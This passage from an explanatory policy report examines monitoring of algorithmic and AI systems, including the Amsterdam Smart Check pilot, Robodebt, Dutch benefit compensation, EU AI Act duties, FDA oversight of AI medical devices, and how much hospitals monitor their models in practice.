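Critics say the city should not have needed a pilot to learn this. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had told the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a model that caught 80% of fraud and wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones in every 1,000. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers also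 investigate many honest people.

The council also objected that even an accurate and unbiased model could violate people's rights. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, similarly questioned whether officials should use past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. This was a political question that no pilot could have settled, yet the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

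The monitoring therefore worked, but it could address only part of the criticism, and it could have been done with less harm to applicants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred. That is a good reason to test models first without consequences for applicants. The city had done this with its first model, and a similar test of the retrained model on new applications might have revealed the reversed bias before it affected anyone.

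The public record of the pilot is also poor. The city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. An official in another city who read the entry would not learn that the pilot had contradicted these claims.

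### Savings without errors

If an office counts only the money it recovers, a false debt looks like a saving. The Australian government had forecast how much Robodebt and related measures would save, and each false debt that someone paid brought it closer to that figure.

The Dutch compensation scheme shows the same problem in reverse. The finance ministry knows how much it has paid, but has no plan to find out how much went to people who were not victims. Reassessing 400 randomly chosen files would be enough to estimate the share of wrongly recognised parents to within about five percentage points, so the ministry is too strict when it argues that a sound conclusion requires reassessing every file. Officials could do this without asking anyone to return money.

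Amsterdam, by contrast, measured wrongful flags as well as forecasting savings, and it stopped its project. But the lawyers' objection to Robodebt applied to every debt based on averaging alone, so officials did not need an error rate to know they had a serious problem. Missing figures therefore cannot be the main reason the scheme continued.

### Making people prove that they owe nothing

Errors are also harder to see when the people affected have to disprove them. Suppose an office sends 1,000 letters claiming a debt, and 600 of the recipients owe nothing. If 400 of those 600 prove it, the office has 600 debts left on its books, a third of them false. If only 100 prove it, the office has 900 debts left, more than half of them false, and the scheme appears more productive because fewer people were able to defend themselves.

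Many Robodebt recipients could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exempt people marked as vulnerable or give them more help, but it applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed. Dutch parents likewise had to produce proof of payments.

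Under Smart Check, unlike Robodebt, a flag led to an investigation in which city staff had to find the fault. The city therefore knew that more than half of its investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. Robodebt's design could not provide such a count of mistakes. Honest applicants in the city could still face delayed payments, requests for bank records or a visit to their home.

### Settling appeals one at a time

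A person who wins an appeal gets their debt cancelled, but the office can keep using the same method on everyone else. When the Australian department lost individual cases, it did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view. People who did not challenge their debts had no way of knowing that others had won on the same grounds. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings in future.

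This explanation does not fully account for the Dutch case. Parents' appeals reached the country's highest court for benefit disputes, which published its judgments and for years sided with the tax authority. Anyone could see the pattern, but the court treated it as the correct application of the law. Publishing the rulings could not help those parents until judges or parliament were willing to change the rule.

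Secrecy does not fully explain why warnings about Robodebt went unheeded either, because the scheme had drawn public criticism by the end of 2016. Ministers could dispute the complaint that it was unfair. Publishing the rulings would have given critics a series of legal findings that it was unlawful, which would have been harder to dispute.

### The cost of admitting a fault

Every debt the government collected made Robodebt more expensive to abandon. Admitting in early 2016 that averaging was unlawful would have meant repaying relatively few people. By 2019, it meant repaying hundreds of thousands and explaining why earlier advice had not stopped the scheme. The evidence does not show how much this influenced each official, but all of them had a reason to put off the decision.

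Amsterdam could stop easily because the pilot was small and the city had presented it as a test. After the childcare benefits scandal, continuing with a biased algorithm was probably also riskier politically than stopping. Groot Wassink later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

Dutch officials did not heed later warnings about compensation, even though the government had by then admitted harming people, resigned and started paying. Avoiding such an admission therefore cannot be the only reason governments ignore warnings. Acting on the later warnings would have threatened a new public commitment to compensate victims generously, and any official who did so risked seeming to accuse wronged parents of fraud again. Once a government has publicly defended a policy, officials may find it as hard to correct when it is too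 generous as when it is too harsh.

Even Amsterdam acted on only half of its evidence. It ended the Smart Check pilot but returned screening to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Correcting the caseworkers' bias would be harder than ending the pilot, because the city would have to admit that it had treated applicants unequally for years.

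## Who is required to monitor, and how much monitoring is done?

Amsterdam voluntarily measured how often its welfare model wrongly flagged people. Some laws now require organisations to monitor AI systems and act on what they find. Most of these requirements have not yet taken effect in the European Union, and in American health care they apply mainly to medical device makers. Much of the remaining monitoring is voluntary, and many hospitals do little of it.

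### The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for *high-risk* systems. Some of these systems help people make important decisions, such as those about jobs, school places or public benefits. Others are part of products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. The Act divides responsibility for meeting the requirements between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

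Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the Act, but Robodebt probably wouldn't count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and Robodebt's software followed a fixed rule that people had written. A European government could therefore run a scheme like Robodebt without having to monitor it under the Act.

Four articles of the Act together form something like a corrective loop.

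| Article | Who must act | Duty | Example for a hospital's deterioration alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | The vendor tracks missed deteriorations across its customers |
| 26 | Deployer | Watch the system, and suspend it if it may be dangerous | The hospital switches the alert off after an update garbles blood results |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | The vendor reports that the alert discriminates against patients from one ethnic group |
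| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements | The vendor repairs the update and tells other hospitals |

The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation it prepares before selling the system. Under this plan, the provider checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It does not have to find out whether patients benefit. The alerts in Bailey's trial were accurate but did not change patients' outcomes, and their provider could still have complied in full.

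A hospital bases its monitoring on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions will probably lead to weak monitoring. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who these people are before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management. In practice, somebody has to be able to override the device immediately, suspend it across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again.

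The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden fault, but not a cancer found a year after the AI cleared a mammogram.

### When the European duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a law that postponed many of them came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards for compliance.

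Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 20 and 26 and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they too apply only to high-risk systems, so authorities could hardly enforce them before the definition takes effect. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but for now they have few monitoring duties to enforce.

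The 2024 text also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an old model for years without these duties, even though older models are more likely to have drifted.

A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk just because millions of people use it. But since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents.

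### What counts as a causal link?

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires reporting of any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm. Serious harm includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters because there is often a human action between the software's output and the harm.

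The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its AI system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

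A causal link is hard to establish in a single case because nobody knows what would have happened without the fault. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the Act also treats as high-risk, gives 1,000 seriously ill patients too low a priority. If ambulances had arrived promptly, 100 of them would have died, but with the delay 120 die. The fault caused 20 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 120 is 20/120, or about 17%.

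Of the 120 patients who died, 100 would have died anyway, so the chance that the fault caused any given death is about 17%. A provider that reported only the deaths its system more likely than not caused would therefore report none. If it reported every death the fault might have caused, most of its reports would concern patients who would have died anyway. The Act doesn't define "reasonable likelihood" as a percentage, but 17% seems high enough to require reporting a death, since a report starts an investigation and doesn't settle who was to blame.

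The deadline also has no effect if nobody suspects the AI. When an ambulance arrives late, the crew may blame a busy night or heavy traffic. Somebody has to compare deaths with the software's logs to discover that it ranked the call too low.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on these reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, it covers what makes an incident serious and how the duty fits with other European reporting laws. The 2024 text already removes some overlap with those laws for medical devices. Companies report deaths and injuries involving these devices under device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

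After an incident, the provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. This could slightly delay an urgent repair, but a provider can notify the authorities, save a copy of the faulty version and restore the previous one on the same day.

### Reports about American medical devices

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) write in *FDA Oversight* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed its rules for devices that don't change after sale. A manufacturer must tell the agency within 30 days if it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, it must report within five working days.

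Hospitals have narrower duties. When a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, they must notify the manufacturer within ten working days. For a death, they must also notify the FDA by the same deadline. They do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the FDA may never learn of a near miss, such as a wrong AI recommendation that a nurse notices in time.

The rules also apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. American law excludes many administrative tools and some software that advises clinicians. An AI scribe that only drafts notes generally isn't covered, even though a wrong dose in a note can hurt a patient as badly as a misread scan.

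### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains its model, such as one that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, may need the FDA's permission again before releasing the new version. To avoid applying again for every update, the company can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*.

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model to read images from a new type of scanner.
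2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and how it will inform users. The new version might have to detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs on both old and new scanners.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Retraining on images from the new scanner could make the model worse at reading images from old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the rest of the application.
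5. After the product goes on sale, the company makes a planned change and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan.
6. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules. Detecting a different disease, for instance, would normally require a new application.

ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* calls these plans the most significant innovation in the FDA's work on software that changes. They let a company repair a drifting model sooner and require it to decide what counts as a good result before it sees the data.

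However, the tests are only as reliable as their labels. When staff respond to a deterioration alert, they change the outcomes on which the model is later retrained. If a plan approved yearly retraining on those records in advance, each update could pass the tests while the model became less useful to patients.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative models are harder to regulate this way because they can answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not propose a change in policy or address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt its ideas.

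Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, summarises the paper in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The paper classifies each function of a device by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and how independently the device acts. It uses four levels of independence, shown here with invented examples.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | A chatbot explains what a blood test measures |
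| Action-directing | It advises a patient to go to the emergency department |
| Action-taking under supervision | It prepares a prescription for a doctor to approve |
| Fully autonomous | It changes an insulin dose by itself |

The FDA is considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. Testing would start with *benchmarks*, which are standard tests of a device's knowledge and safety, followed by *clinical confirmation* with real or simulated patients. In one form of confirmation, the device runs on real cases without influencing anyone's care. After approval, the company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for a decline in performance.

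The FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

The exchange makes sense for rare errors, which a small study is likely to miss. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one patient in 1,000, a study of 500 patients has a 61% chance of seeing no such case. Once 100,000 people have used the chatbot, about 100 of them will have received dangerous advice. But clinicians who review only 1,000 of these users' conversations could easily find none, as with the X-ray audits described earlier. Monitoring makes up for a small study only if the company reviews far more cases than the study did.

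A device may also change for reasons outside its manufacturer's control. Many of these products rely on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that another company trains. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that a manufacturer might have to monitor the foundation model as well as its own. According to Lenz, current quality rules require new checks when a company changes a device's design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change.

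The paper attracted more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants clearer criteria. It says the line between non-directive and action-directing output is not obvious, so two companies could classify similar products differently. It also fears that if a small difference in classification brings much heavier duties, companies will design products to stay just below the threshold.

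That concern is reasonable, because a company could reword "go to the emergency department" as "chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack", and a frightened patient might respond to both in the same way. The Chamber therefore wants the duties to increase gradually with risk. It also wants the FDA to test how well a device does particular tasks, because a claim of general "competency" could imply abilities that nobody has tested.

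### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. The contract is separate from ECRI's network for collecting reports of individual AI errors.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI functions. A Taiwanese summary of trade-press coverage, 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, describes the agency's plan with ECRI to monitor how such devices perform in hospitals. Hospitals that join an advisory group will supply 12 months of data from actual use, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. The results will go on a public website with performance dashboards so that regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can spot problems early.

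Combining laboratory tests with hospital data is sensible. In the laboratory, ECRI can test a device on cases with known answers, which avoids the problem of missing labels. The hospital data can reveal faults caused by local equipment, patients or habits.

However, the hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better data than most, so a device could look good on the dashboard and still fail in a small rural hospital. Twelve months is also too short to measure some outcomes, such as cancers that appear between screening rounds. When Schabacker described the contract in November, he gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

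### Federal agencies and frontier developers

American government agencies have their own monitoring duties. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Afterwards it must monitor performance and harm, train the staff who use the system, ensure that people can intervene, and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, so the memorandum's protection depends partly on how often these officers grant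 waivers.

Agencies have a growing number of AI systems to monitor. 康 reports that between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, the number of AI uses rose by 148% within the FDA's own operations and by 78% at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, America's largest public health insurance programmes.

California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require them to report within 72 hours. These state laws are mainly about catastrophic dangers, such as a loss of control over a model. They would not normally cover a chatbot that tells one person the wrong dose of a drug.

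### How much monitoring takes place

The best figures on American hospitals come from a 2023 national survey that Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked one for bias. Wealthier hospitals were more likely to have made these checks.

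These figures probably overstate continuing monitoring, because a hospital could answer yes after a single check before launch. They also don't show whether anybody acted on the results. Even counting single checks, about four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not checked the models' accuracy locally. This is a serious gap because the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied so much between hospitals.

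*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Researchers may have left such arrangements out of their papers, so the review is better evidence of poor reporting than of how many hospitals lack oversight. The sample is also so small that, even if none of the 12 had formal oversight, the true share of deployments with it could be as high as about a quarter.

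Hospitals that want to monitor their AI have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure or which statistical methods to use. Maryland Today's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that there are still no standard tools or datasets for monitoring AI after deployment, a problem the University of Maryland is working on with the FDA.

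Official device reports often don't show whether the AI contributed to a problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices. In 108 of them (25%), the problem might have involved the AI, and another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. The share that involved the AI could be as high as 60%. Even a promptly filed report is of little use to an investigator if it omits the software version and the model's output.

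The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI medical devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement or for a loss or delay of function. Many AI devices reach the market without a study that follows patients forward in time, because the company only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

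Part of that 43% is due to the study's timing, because devices the FDA authorised in 2024 could have had only early recalls by the time the researchers looked. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices is also only weak evidence that they are safe, since someone has to notice a fault before a device can be recalled.

Evidence of benefit is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. For three, researchers had evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed unregistered studies and papers that don't name the product, but it would have to have missed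 hundreds to change the conclusion that such evidence is rare.

This evidence weakens the case for approving devices with less testing in exchange for later monitoring. If the FDA reduces testing requirements before hospitals and companies can do that monitoring, patients will be treated with less-tested devices without the monitoring meant to make up for it.

### Who should carry the burden?

Device makers mostly oppose separate monitoring rules. In response to an earlier FDA request for comments, they asked the agency to rely on the quality-management rules they already follow, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules already require companies to investigate complaints and correct faults. A second system could make staff report the same fault twice, with different definitions and deadlines, and leave them less time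 to repair it.

Monitoring costs can also favour large companies. If a monitoring system costs $1 million a year to run, a company with 1,000 hospital customers pays $1,000 per hospital, while a company with 20 pays $50,000 per hospital. ArentFox Schiff argue that rules covering a product's whole life are concentrating the market for health care AI in this way. Concentration would also reduce safety if it left hospitals with fewer alternatives to a faulty product.

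Hospitals object to the monitoring work they would have to do themselves. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. It also warned that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients lack the resources and infrastructure for this work.

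Even with extra staff, small hospitals would have too few cases to measure a model's miss rate quickly. As calculated earlier, estimating a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes about 138 confirmed cases. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year would need about three and a half years to collect them, and the vendor would probably have updated the model by then.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that testing before sale is necessary but not enough, because some faults appear only after the data gradually change or when something unusual happens. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes monitoring after launch as essential but rarely funded and even less often required.

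Hospitals and companies are unlikely to do enough monitoring voluntarily, partly for economic reasons. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model, and finding a hidden fault would cost one of them $100,000 in monitoring. Finding it would prevent $60,000 of harm at each hospital, or $3 million in total. But no hospital gains by paying for the work alone, so each is better off waiting for another to do it. A hospital that finds a fault may also have to explain it to patients and their lawyers, and a vendor that publishes one may lose sales.

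The same figures support part of the industry's argument. If the law required each of the 50 hospitals to look for the same fault, together they would spend $5 million to prevent $3 million of harm. If they shared one investigation, each would pay $2,000. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to do most of the monitoring for faults in the model itself, and for an independent body such as ECRI to check the vendor's results.

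Some faults exist at only one hospital, such as a mislabelled blood test or a scanner whose images the model misreads. A national average would hide these faults, and people outside the hospital may be unable to find them. The American College of Radiology, according to its own summary of its comments, stressed local governance and local testing before a hospital starts using a system. A small hospital could do a few simple checks itself, such as confirming that every scan reaches the model and that the number of alerts has not suddenly changed, and leave estimates of accuracy to a shared programme.

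Models that hospitals build for themselves don't fit this division, because no vendor or other customer shares the work. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such centres often have the experts to monitor a model well, but the people who check it may be colleagues of those who built it.
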